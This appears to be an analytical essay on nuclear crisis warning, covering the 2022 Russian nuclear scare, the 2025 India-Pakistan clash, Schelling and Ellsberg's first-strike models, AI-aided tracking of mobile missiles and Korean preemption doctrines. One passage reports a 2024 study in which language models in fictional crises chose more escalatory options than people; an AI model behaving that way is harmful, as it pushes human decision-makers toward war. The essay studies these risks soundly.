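In September 2022 Ukrainian forces routed the Russian army in the Kharkiv region and pushed toward Kherson in the south. On September 21 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available" to defend its territory, adding, "This is not a bluff." He then told Russians that Kherson was part of Russia. American officials feared that he would see a disastrous defeat there as a threat to the Russian state and might use a non-strategic nuclear weapon to prevent it.

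Accounts of the intelligence behind this fear differ. Associated Press' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* summarizes Bob Woodward's book *War*. According to Woodward, the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use had risen from 5 to 10 percent, and in late September a new assessment raised it to 50 percent if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022*, which draws on a New York Times report, places the jump in October and attributes it to an intercepted conversation in which General Sergei Surovikin discussed using nuclear weapons to keep Ukrainian troops from crossing the Dnieper River and reaching Crimea.

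However, KSL's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*, an article from that autumn, cites two sources who said the concern rested mainly on Putin's rhetoric and state of mind, not on hard intelligence. The sources may not have seen the most secret reports, or the stronger evidence may have arrived later.

The 50 percent figure is easy to misread because it applied to only one scenario. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger) explains that the CIA thought the chance of nuclear use might rise to 50 percent or more if Ukrainian forces destroyed the Russian lines and looked ready to retake Crimea. If there was a 20 percent chance of such a collapse, and a 5 percent chance of nuclear use without one, the overall chance would have been 14 percent. That is still frightening, but the summary of *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) gives the likelihood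 as "fifty percent or higher" without mentioning the scenario.

It is also unclear how close the people in these conversations were to Putin, who would have made the decision. Woodward refers to "credible conversations inside the Kremlin" indicating that Putin was seriously considering nuclear use. But Sciutto, in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, quotes a senior official as saying that "lower levels of the Russian system" were discussing it. The Moscow Times, citing the New York Times, reported that Putin did not take part in the military officials' conversations. Generals routinely discuss options that their leaders never choose. American officials disagreed about the quality of the intelligence and how to interpret it.

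#### The missing warhead movements

The United States watched for warheads leaving storage. On November 2, The Kyiv Independent's *NYT* (2022) relayed that American officials had no evidence that Russia was moving nuclear weapons or otherwise preparing a strike. The senior official told Sciutto that the United States never saw any of the steps it would have expected if Russia had been "going down a path toward using nuclear weapons".

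Officials found this reassuring but not conclusive. According to KSL, they had said they could detect movements even of smaller warheads. The official who spoke to Sciutto was less confident, and said the United States might not have known if Russia had been preparing only one or a few low-yield weapons. That difference matters because finding nothing is reassuring only if analysts would probably have detected real preparations.

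Even a perfect search of the depots could only have shown that Russia had not started to move warheads. Putin could have decided to use them before any were moved. In October, The Moscow Times (2022) called that decision the most important step and the one intelligence services were least likely to detect. Quiet depots suggested that some time remained, but they did not show what Putin intended to do.

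Perkovich reports "vague allusions" that the secret intelligence included some activity, possibly to prepare non-strategic weapons. This contradicts the official accounts, and he gives no details. He concludes that autumn 2022 was the only time during the war that Russia posed a serious nuclear threat. But his chart of the episode assumes physical preparations for the sake of illustration, because no details of any are public. If Russia made no such preparations, the threat was less urgent by his own criteria.

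Software that checked every picture of every depot might have helped analysts detect a larger share of small movements, which would have made it more reassuring when they saw none. It could also have translated intercepted calls sooner, but it could not have shown officials whether Surovikin was making a plan or complaining about the war.

#### What Washington did

In late summer, the National Security Council began holding meetings to plan what to do if there was clear evidence of a coming attack and how to respond if one came without warning.

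President Biden told his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to tell the Russians how the United States would respond. Biden also sent Putin a message warning of "catastrophic consequences". Secretary of State Antony Blinken and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to their Russian counterparts. CIA Director William Burns traveled to Turkey to meet the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, to pass on the warning and find out what Russia intended.

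On October 21, about three weeks after the assessment Woodward describes, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called the Russian defense minister, Sergei Shoigu. Austin said the United States would reconsider its limits on weapons for Ukraine if Russia used a nuclear weapon on any scale. Shoigu replied that he did not take kindly to threats, and Austin said he didn't make them. The two men disagreed about whether Austin had given a warning or made a threat.

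Direct contact did not end the ambiguity. That month Shoigu called American, British, French and Turkish defense officials to say that Ukraine might set off a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. American officials thought the claim was false and feared that Russia was preparing an excuse for its own nuclear attack. NATO and Russia were also holding nuclear exercises, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, so each side had to interpret innocent nuclear activity by the other.

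The Biden administration consulted its closest allies and asked other governments, especially those of China and India, to speak to Moscow. According to Woodward, Xi Jinping agreed to warn Putin. In November Biden and Xi met and jointly opposed using or threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and G20 leaders declared such threats "inadmissible". The administration avoided nuclear threats of its own. Perkovich observes that senior officials did not even say, as they usually do, that all options were on the table.

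#### Did the warning make a difference?

The warning clearly changed American behavior and gave the government weeks to use almost every diplomatic option available. It is unknown whether the warning changed Russian behavior. One official told Sciutto that Chinese and Indian pressure "may have had some effect", but added, "I can't demonstrate this positively." *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviews the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concludes that all of them can explain Russia's restraint to some degree, with fear of retaliation and the international taboo against nuclear use standing out.

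Another, simpler explanation for why Russia didn't use nuclear weapons is that the scenario the CIA feared most never happened. In November the Russian army withdrew from the western part of the Kherson region before Ukrainian forces could surround it, and Crimea was never in immediate danger. So the absence of a nuclear attack doesn't show whether the 50 percent estimate was right or whether American warnings worked.

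Pavlenko thinks the scare was a Russian deception. He says that Russia planted documents about a nuclear strike in the Black Sea through agents it had identified, and that the resulting fear stalled arms deliveries when Ukraine was winning. The absence of warhead movements would fit this theory, but it would also fit a real plan that Putin had not yet approved.

Some of Pavlenko's story is doubtful. He says that Russia lowered the nuclear threshold in its official doctrine to make the planted documents more convincing, but Euromaidan Press' own timeline puts this change in November 2024, two years later. He also has an interest in persuading Western governments to ignore Russian threats. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* reports that Burns, who had access to the secret evidence, still spoke in 2024 of a "genuine risk". But Pavlenko is right about the broader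 point that an adversary can benefit from a false warning without firing anything, if the warning persuades leaders to hold back.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and Pakistan retaliated. A ceasefire took effect on May 10. President Trump said afterwards that the United States had stopped what "could have been a bad nuclear war".

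No public evidence shows that India or Pakistan was preparing a nuclear strike. Yusuf and Zeb write that both countries normally keep their nuclear forces several steps away from use. They found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun those steps in any of five crises between 2001 and 2025. Perkovich reports that Pakistani and Indian analysts in the same research project agreed that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. Yusuf is a former national security adviser of Pakistan and Sood a former Indian diplomat, so each has some reason to portray his own government as responsible. Their agreement about the other side is more persuasive.

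Sood quotes a New York Times explanation that Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio stepped in because they feared the conflict "might quickly go nuclear". They may have had secret intelligence, but they had reason enough to be afraid without it, since two nuclear-armed countries were already attacking each other. South Asia Times' *The Architecture of Restraint* credits the ceasefire to American mediation and to the military hotline, which the two countries did use this time.

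The lack of nuclear preparations may make the crisis seem safer than it was. The News International's *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff* (2026) challenges Perkovich and others for treating most South Asian nuclear signals as noise. BASIC, a British think tank, doubts that governments can keep such fighting under control when signals and misperceptions affect each other unpredictably. Leaders who have taken no nuclear steps by the fourth day of a war might still take some later. American mediation may therefore have reduced a real danger, but there is no public evidence that strategic warning of nuclear preparations prompted it.

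### Do leaders ignore warnings?

An influential argument holds that better warning would often make little difference. Betts (1982) argues in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe their intelligence services, not because the services fail to warn them. In his account, Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might seem provocative. War on the Rocks' *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* similarly recounts that American forces picked up many signs of Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950, but General Douglas MacArthur and his staff refused to act because they thought it would be irrational for China to intervene.

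Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gives Betts some support. Months of warning did not persuade the French and German governments that Russia would invade. Ukraine itself also hesitated. In January its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly asked Western leaders not to spread panic, which was already hurting the country's economy.

But the invasion also counts against the argument. American and British leaders believed their intelligence services and spent months warning others, and Russia invaded anyway. In several European countries, the intelligence services doubted that Russia would mount a full invasion, so their leaders were not ignoring the experts. Kargil is also a counterexample, because Indian intelligence missed the preparations.

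The 2022 warning was also partly a success and partly a failure. Washington predicted the attack but, as the Modern War Institute points out, was surprised by how well Ukraine resisted. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues for judging warnings in finer categories than success and failure. A government could then be rated well for predicting whether and when an attack would come, but badly for predicting what would follow.

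Studies of surprise attacks also begin with attacks that happened, so the people who doubted the warning were wrong by definition. To judge whether disbelief is a bad habit, one would have to include the times leaders doubted a warning and no attack came. In the spring of 2021, for example, anyone who doubted that the Russian troops around Ukraine were about to invade was right. When most warnings of an event are false, some disbelief is reasonable.

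Betts's argument is strongest on delay. Leaders can order more satellite pictures or make a phone call without being certain of an attack, so doubt is a poor reason to do nothing. In autumn 2022 the Biden administration took many such steps while still unsure what Putin intended. Dispersing nuclear forces is a harder choice, because even a leader who fully believes a warning may worry, as Stalin did, that defensive measures will provoke the attack he is trying to avoid.

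## When could ambiguous signs lead a state to strike first?

A state could strike first on ambiguous signs if its leaders thought that being attacked would be far worse than starting the war themselves. Even a 10 percent chance of being attacked could make a first strike seem the safer choice if they expected its consequences to be mild enough.

Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg worked out this logic around 1960. Both were economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military. Their models help explain why better surveillance could make a first strike either less or more likely. Pictures that reveal an adversary's preparations can also reveal where its missiles are.

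### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he fears the burglar is about to, and the burglar, expecting this, may shoot first.

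Schelling suspected that such fears would multiply, but his first model showed that they need not do so between two calculating opponents. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. He scored peace as 1, a simultaneous attack as 0, a successful surprise attack as 0.5 and being surprised as −0.5. With those scores, a side prefers to hold back as long as the other's chance of attacking is below 50 percent.

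Mutual fear either adds nothing to the existing risk of war or makes war certain. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking even without that fear, neither has a reason to strike in self-defense, and each can see that the other has none. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other should attack in self-defense, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

Fear can grow step by step if both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. In Schelling's example, a system may register a seagull as an attacking plane, or the reverse. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence of an attack before it responds, so it is more likely to attack by mistake. Its adversary is then in greater danger and has a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

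Some invented numbers show how much mutual fear can raise the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose each side in a crisis would have a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake if it saw no danger from the other, and each percentage point of danger it sees adds half a point to that chance. Their chances will settle at 4 percent each. If each point of danger adds 0.9 points instead, they will settle at 20 percent. If it adds a full point or more, the risk keeps rising.

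Schelling found that two equally trustworthy sides required to have identical warning systems could be better off with none. This holds only if neither side would then prefer a surprise attack to peace, and few governments would assume that of an adversary. He also warned that some technical improvements could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

His model assumes that an alarm leads straight to an attack. That is closer to missile warning than to strategic warning, which gives leaders time to make a phone call or get another image. The danger is that they may not want to use that time.

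### How likely must an attack seem?

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated how likely an adversary's attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. He called this probability the critical risk.

Suppose that peace costs nothing, striking first costs F and being struck first costs S. F is more than zero because even a successful attacker may suffer retaliation, fallout and the loss of allies. If p is the chance that the adversary will attack, the expected cost of waiting is p × S. The cost of striking is F, whether or not the adversary was going to attack. A leader who wants to minimize the expected loss will therefore strike only if p × S is greater than F, which means:

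p > F ÷ S

If S is 100 and F is 60, the critical risk is 60 percent. If F is only 10, the critical risk is 10 percent, and a leader who believed there was an 11 percent chance of attack would strike even though they thought an attack was unlikely.

A leader who counted one exercise as five independent signs would put the chance of attack at 71 percent instead of 3 percent, and would wrongly conclude that it was above both thresholds.

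Survivable forces raise the critical risk. If an adversary can retaliate with nearly full force after absorbing a first strike, F may be 95 and the critical risk 95 percent. If striking first would be as bad as being struck, F equals S, and even certainty of an attack would give no reason to strike first. A state's own survivable forces can also raise the critical risk, because being struck first does less damage to its military position. If that reduces S from 100 to 75 while F stays at 60, the critical risk rises from 60 to 80 percent.

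This reasoning led Schelling to suggest that Americans should perhaps hope there was no way to detect Soviet submarines, even though he thought the US Navy had to keep looking for one. If the Soviet Union was sure that its submarines could not be found, it would have less reason to fear an American first strike and so less reason to launch its own. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article from December 1960, applies the same idea in calling for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash.

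Weapons that are powerful but easy to destroy have the opposite effect. Ellsberg's example was a plan to base unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would do little to deter a well-planned Soviet attack, which would destroy most of them, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If they raised S for the Soviet Union from 100 to 150 and left F at 60, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 60 to 40 percent. Soviet leaders might also think an American attack more likely, since the United States would have more to gain from one. Ellsberg concluded that such missiles might make deterrence less reliable, even though each one added to American strength.

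### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares striking now with doing nothing, but leaders with strategic warning can also wait for more evidence. Suppose F is 10, S is 100, and a leader thinks there is a 15 percent chance of an attack this week but only a 2 percent chance of one tonight. A satellite picture tomorrow will show whether the preparations are real.

Waiting for the picture is much better than striking at once, even though striking meets the formula's test because 15 percent is above the threshold of 10 percent. Waiting has an expected loss of 2 from tonight's risk, plus 1.3 from the 13 percent chance that the picture will confirm a coming attack and the leader will strike tomorrow. The total is 3.3, compared with 10 for striking at once. Lead time is valuable here because it lets the leader avoid a war that would probably have been a mistake.

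Real leaders also don't know F or S. They may not know how many enemy missiles would survive a first strike, or whether the enemy would fire those missiles at cities. According to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), many people facing such unclear odds act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 7 percent might therefore act as if it were 12 percent, and so cross a threshold of 10 percent. But uncertainty about whether a first strike would work has the reverse effect, because a leader who expects the worst from the strike will treat F as higher and be more reluctant to order it.

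The formula also treats p as a fact about the adversary, although p depends partly on what the adversary thinks of the leader doing the calculation. Nor does it cover decisions made without calculation, and Ellsberg acknowledged that a government might act on impulse or lose control of its subordinates. He called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions", which is fair, because it helps to identify which changes are dangerous even though no government could obtain the numbers to apply it reliably.

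### Surveillance can change both sides of the comparison

Surveillance can raise p by revealing activity that looks like preparation for an attack. It can also lower F by locating the adversary's launchers, because a first strike would then destroy more of them and leave fewer to retaliate. Either change alone may be harmless.

In this invented case, S is 100. F is 60 while the launchers are hidden and 15 once the observer has found them.

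| Estimated chance of attack | Launchers hidden: threshold 60% | Launchers located: threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | Wait |
| 20% | Wait | Strike |

A government that bought satellites purely for warning could unintentionally end up in the bottom right corner of the table. Its analysts would see more alarming activity in the satellite images, and its generals would also learn from them where to aim.

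Schelling saw this problem in proposals for the two superpowers to inspect each other's forces, because inspectors who can confirm that missiles are not about to launch also know where the missiles are. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilized a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which the United States relied for retaliation. It was much safer for the Soviet Union to know that such things sometimes happened than to learn of one while the bombers were still immobilized.

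In a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Hersman and colleagues call one version of this danger "provocation". A state that begins watching its opponent for defensive reasons may discover a chance to disarm it and decide to strike. The opponent may also discover the surveillance, assume that a strike will follow and attack first. The researchers think transparency tends to have a calming effect when both sides could retaliate after any attack. But when one side is much weaker, better knowledge of its launchers can push both sides toward using nuclear weapons first.

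Some methods of surveillance look more threatening than others. A satellite passes over every country on its path, but an aerial or underwater drone may have to enter the other side's territory. Because no crew is at risk, governments may be more willing both to send drones and to shoot them down. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, saying it had entered Iranian airspace, which US officials disputed. The United States reportedly prepared strikes on Iranian military sites in response before the president called them off. Intrusions into computer networks are even harder to interpret, because spying on a network and preparing to disable it can begin in the same way.

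But CSIS also says that monitoring nuclear forces can confirm that a state is keeping its promises and create time for diplomacy. In the table, that would mean moving from 20 percent to 5 percent, where finding the launchers no longer leads to a strike.

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 analysis by Chernavskikh and Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), applies similar reasoning to AI outside nuclear command systems. AI that improves an adversary's surveillance and targeting could make a state feel it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. It could also embolden the adversary to attack those weapons. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would not remove either risk, because conventional forces could find and strike the weapons.

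SIPRI is also concerned that even an AI system that only organizes information can lead an official toward an alarming conclusion through its layout or choice of words. Its analysis cites a 2024 study in which language models playing through fictional crises often chose more escalatory options than people did. The study is weak evidence about today's much more capable models, and no government has to let a model choose. The concern about presentation is more durable because it also applies to systems that recommend nothing.

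### Can AI track mobile missiles?

The effect on F depends largely on whether AI can find mobile missiles. Silos stay in place, and submarines at sea are very hard to find. Mobile launchers are harder to find than silos but easier to find than submarines, and several nuclear states rely on them.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the question in an interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. They think AI is well suited to finding launchers. The United States probably has many pictures to train it on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then the area it has to hit, by orders of magnitude.

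Some analysts doubt that better tracking of mobile missiles would be enough to make a disarming strike attractive. Missile crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, hang netting over roads, and send out decoys, which are cheap compared with the satellites looking for them. An attacker also needs to destroy nearly every weapon at once, and it cannot rehearse against the real target.

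A short calculation supports their doubts, at least for large forces. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and success against one doesn't affect the others. The chance of destroying every launcher is about 0.6 percent for a force of 100 and 54 percent for a force of 12. If decoys cut the chance per launcher to 80 percent, the chance of destroying all 12 would fall to about 7 percent.

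SIPRI similarly expects important parts of the large, varied arsenals to remain able to retaliate in the near term, but it thinks smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Schelling had earlier calculated that if each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to 100, and about 2,400 to reduce a force of 800 to 100.

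The blogger pimpale is more confident that an attacker could succeed. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make research and manufacturing so cheap that the United States or China could afford huge satellite networks and find most launchers even after they had dispersed. Missile defenses would intercept missiles fired from the launchers the attacker missed. This scenario requires roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit and an opponent that falls behind for years without catching up. Pimpale is forecasting what money and engineering could do, whereas Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly ask whether a president would trust the result.

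A more immediate argument in the essay is that an attacker striking without warning would need to track hardly any Russian or Chinese mobile launchers, because both countries keep them in garrisons in peacetime. Tracking becomes important only after an alert sends the launchers into the countryside.

Beliefs about tracking may be as dangerous as tracking itself. Horowitz and colleagues thought automation was more likely to be seen by others as improving counterforce than to actually improve it. Software is harder to observe than missiles or ships. Winter-Levy pointed out that a country could greatly improve its analysis of data it already collects without its rivals noticing. Those rivals might then feel safe when they were not. A nervous government could also imagine a breakthrough that had never happened, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

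### Why the watched state may look more threatening

A state that fears an attack on its launchers has good reasons to disperse them, raise its alert level or give local commanders more authority to fire. An observer would also expect to see these actions if the state were preparing to attack.

Suppose the observer starts with a 2 percent estimate of the chance of an attack, then sees launchers leave their garrison. If it believes dispersal is four times as likely before an attack as at other times, its estimate rises to about 7.5 percent. A second sign of the same strength, such as a change in communications, raises it to about 25 percent. But if the state dispersed its launchers because it had noticed the observer's increased surveillance, the observer partly caused the signs, and they may be almost no evidence of an attack.

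Dispersal also makes a first strike less attractive, because launchers in the forest are harder to destroy, which raises F. The most dangerous time may therefore be just before the launchers leave, when the observer sees preparations and knows that its opportunity to strike them is about to end.

In the earlier example, the leader could wait overnight for the picture at an expected cost of 3.3, because a strike tomorrow would cost the same as a strike tonight. If the launchers will disperse before morning, raising the cost of a strike tomorrow from 10 to 60, the expected cost of waiting rises to 9.8, almost as much as the 10 for striking at once. The leader then has almost no reason to wait for better evidence, even though the evidence of attack is no stronger.

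High alert also becomes harder to sustain over time. Schelling noted that bombers in the air run out of fuel and their crews get tired. An opponent deterred by the alert might wait for it to end. Leaders who expect this could feel pressure to attack while their forces are still ready. An alert that makes a country safer at the start of a crisis may therefore put both sides under time pressure within days.

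### Korea

North and South Korea are the clearest current example of two opponents who each plan to act on signs that the other is about to attack.

South Korea has no nuclear weapons. Its "three-axis" defense system consists of a preemptive strike plan called Kill Chain, missile defense, and massive conventional retaliation against the North Korean leadership. Under Kill Chain, South Korean forces would look for signs that North Korea was about to launch a nuclear missile and destroy the missile on the ground with precise conventional weapons. In the early 2010s, officials said they aimed to do this within about 30 minutes, including one minute to detect the threat, one to identify it and three to decide.

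Kill Chain relies on warning that is strategic in the sense that it comes before launch. But its schedule gives leaders less time to decide than an American president might have with missiles already in flight.

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law on when it may use nuclear weapons. The law permits their use if the country's leaders judge that a nuclear attack is imminent, or that a non-nuclear attack is imminent against the leadership, the nuclear command or important strategic targets. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

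A Kill Chain strike would clearly meet these conditions even though it would be non-nuclear, and so would convincing signs that one was coming. The law followed open discussion of preemption in South Korea. In January of that year Yoon Suk-yeol, who soon became president, had said that a preemptive strike might be the only way to stop a nuclear-armed missile. His remarks may not have caused the law, since North Korea had claimed a right to preempt long before.

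The two policies could make a crisis worse. North Korea might move its launchers out of their shelters because it feared Kill Chain. South Korea could read the movement as preparation for a launch and get its own missiles ready. North Korean leaders would then have evidence of an imminent attack on their nuclear forces. Both governments might have accurate reports and still be wrong about each other's intentions. Hersman and colleagues give a similar warning about American surveillance. If North Korea believed that the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to them, whatever the aircraft's real task.

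#### More satellites and AI

South Korea is watching North Korea much more closely. Between December 2023 and November 2025 it put five military reconnaissance satellites into orbit, four of which use radar. Together they are meant to pass over the North about every two hours. The military plans to add dozens of small satellites by around 2030, which would cut the interval to roughly 30 minutes.

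The shorter interval between satellite passes would greatly reduce the area to search. A launcher moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel 60 kilometers in two hours, so the next satellite may have to search a circle of about 11,300 square kilometers. After half an hour, the circle covers only about 700 square kilometers. Mountains and the limited number of suitable roads would shrink it further, but tunnels would help the launcher hide.

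So many passes will produce far more images than analysts can study by hand, particularly on a 30-minute schedule. South Korea's Defense Innovation 4.0 program, announced in 2023, is meant to bring AI into use throughout the armed forces, and image analysis is one of the technology's most mature uses. Radar satellites can give the software more data. CSIS reports that advances in data processing allow these satellites to detect moving targets and measure their speed and direction.

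North Korea is trying to improve its surveillance from a much lower base. It put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023. In March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting new reconnaissance drones and attack drones that they said used AI, and he called for unmanned systems and AI to have top priority. If North Korea's sensors are poor, its leaders may have to guess whether activity at a South Korean missile base is an exercise. Better sensors might reassure them but would also improve North Korea's targeting.

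#### Would either side really strike?

The critical-risk calculation suggests that both governments have strong reasons to hold back. For South Korea, F is high because North Korean artillery and missiles can reach the Seoul area, where about half the country's people live. Even if the North had only 12 nuclear launchers and each had a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one survived. South Korea would also have to consider its American ally, whose troops would be among the targets.

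North Korea's position is more extreme. A nuclear strike would probably bring the end of its government, as American officials have repeatedly threatened, so F is nearly as high as it can be. But its leaders may expect the same end from an attack by the United States and South Korea. Suppose they score the end of their rule as 100 and think a nuclear strike would have a 30 percent chance of shocking their enemies into stopping. F is then 70, and they would strike if they thought the chance of attack was above 70 percent, which is a high threshold but well short of certainty. If they expected to lose their missiles within the hour, they might feel unable to wait for better evidence.

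The record so far is reassuring. North Korea fired dozens of ballistic missiles in 2022 alone, and South Korea did not try to destroy any of them before launch. Its leaders evidently distinguish preparations for a test from preparations for an attack, or at least assume a test when they are unsure. But those launches took place in peacetime. During a war, South Korea's leaders would think the same activity at the same site much more likely to precede an attack.

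### Why preemptive wars are rare

States seldom go to war because they fear an imminent attack, which is the best evidence against the concerns in this section. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classified only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that even these wars had other causes too, such as long-standing hostility.

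Reiter thinks the political damage from striking first helps explain why states so rarely do it. On the morning of October 6, 1973, for example, Israeli leaders had firm warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the chief of staff proposed striking first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it appeared to have started the war. In the formula, the possible loss of an ally made F too high even though p was close to 100 percent.

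The nuclear record is also somewhat reassuring. Horowitz and colleagues found no known case of an accidental war, although accidents have raised tensions many times. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, says the most important reason was probably moral aversion to starting a war. But that attack would have been preventive, meant to head off a future danger. Leaders who believe missiles will hit their cities tomorrow may overcome their scruples more easily.

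Reiter counted wars rather than crises, so his figures don't show how often states that fear an imminent attack strike first. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many times leaders seriously feared such an attack, including the times when nothing happened. Three preemptive wars would be a rate of 50 percent if there were six such occasions, but 1 percent if there were 300.

Most of the wars he studied also took place before nuclear weapons existed, and all of them took place before a government could hope to track mobile launchers from orbit. Preemption may have been rare partly because it seldom seemed likely to disarm the enemy. If AI made it seem more likely to do so, the past would be a less useful guide.

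There have also been too few nuclear crises to rule out a substantial risk of a preemptive strike. If there had been 20 serious crises, each with a 10 percent chance of a preemptive strike, the chance of getting through all 20 without one would still be 12 percent.

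## How could warning be used without provoking an attack?

A government can use an early warning safely if it first tries to learn more and avoids anything its adversary could mistake for attack preparations. The adversary can help by giving notice of harmless activity before it appears in satellite images.

Proposals for using warning without provoking an attack range from rules for writing reports to pledges between presidents, and they would prevent different failures. For example, a pledge to keep humans in charge of launching missiles would not stop an analyst from counting one military exercise as five separate signs of an attack.

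### What a warning should contain

A warning should give a range for the chance of an attack and a probability for each innocent explanation. Since the figures have to add up to 100 percent, an analyst who raises the chance of an attack must decide which innocent explanation has become less likely.

The report should also give the origin of each piece of evidence, note any single event that could explain several pieces at once, and say where software helped. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran Maven in its early years, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may not realize that AI has shaped their picture of events. He wants agencies to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would show readers which parts of a summary to check against the originals, though it would not make the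 summary accurate.

Here is a specimen report on six trucks leaving a warhead depot in Norland, an invented country. The numbers are invented too.

| Item | Report, Tuesday, 23:00 |
|---|---|
| Event | Six heavy trucks left Depot 4 at 19:40. They may be carrying nuclear warheads, but we have not confirmed this. |
| Possible explanations | Exercise: 45%. Maintenance: 30%. Precaution by a government that fears attack: 20%. Preparation for a nuclear attack: 5% (range 1–10%). |
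| Evidence and origin | Radar satellite picture of the trucks. Intercepted radio traffic from the guard unit, at three times its usual volume, which we cannot decipher. Public notice closing a railway line on Wednesday. An ally also reported the trucks, but from the same picture, so we have not counted its report. |
| Possible common cause | One exercise would explain all of this evidence. |
| Use of AI | A detector found the trucks and an analyst confirmed them. A language model translated the railway notice and a linguist checked it. |
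| What we cannot see | No satellite has passed over the missile garages at Base 9 since Monday. We would probably miss preparations to fire silo missiles. |
| Our own activity | Our bombers flew near Norland's border on Monday and may have alarmed its government. |
| Next test | A satellite will pass over Base 9 at 11:00 on Wednesday. If launchers have left their garages, the chance of attack rises to about 14%. If they are still inside, it falls below 1%. |
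| Second team's view | The chance of attack is 2%. The team thinks Norland is probably reacting to our bombers. |
| Earliest possible attack | Thursday morning (low confidence). |
| Suggested steps | Photograph Base 9. Ask Norland about exercises over the military hotline. Postpone Thursday's bomber flight. Do not disperse forces or raise the alert level on this evidence. |

The next test is useful because it could lower the estimate as well as raise it. The figures assume a 90 percent chance that the launchers would be out by then if Norland were preparing an attack, and a 30 percent chance if it were not. The Stasi's proposed additions to the RYAN list could not have lowered an estimate, because they counted both unusual and normal activity as signs of attack.

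The report gives a 5 percent chance of nuclear attack and a 20 percent chance that Norland is afraid of being attacked. A leader who saw only the first figure might want to put bombers on alert at once, but that would seem to confirm Norland's fear. Postponing a flight might ease it.

### Checking and testing the system

A separate team could catch errors that pass unnoticed from one program to the next. The team would need the original pictures and transcripts, because a finished summary may already contain the mistake. It should also use different software or none, since two teams relying on the same detector will miss the same things. Agencies should score both teams' past estimates, because a team that objects to every warning or approves every one doesn't help distinguish real warnings from false ones.

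Agencies can also test a system on past crises, but there are too few to prove much. Suppose a system raises no false alarms in tests on 20 crises that ended peacefully. A system that raises false alarms in 14 percent of such crises would still have about a 5 percent chance of achieving that result, so the test could not confidently rule out a rate that high.

Exercises provide more opportunities for testing. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, recommends that nuclear exercises include systems that depend on new technology. It also recommends that governments assess how well these systems perform and withstand disruption when reviewing their nuclear forces.

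An exercise can test the people as well as the software. Its organizers could insert a false warning based on an outdated database entry and see whether anyone asks how old the entry is. They could also switch the system off halfway through to see whether officers can do the work without it. But participants know that no real missiles are coming, so they may perform better than they would in a real crisis.

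### Time to reassess

Dennis Phua argues in a June 2026 RSIS commentary that leaders often need less confidence to respond to a warning than to understand it. They may reasonably order precautions while unsure what an adversary is doing. The adversary then reacts to the precautions, and the leaders have to interpret behavior they partly caused.

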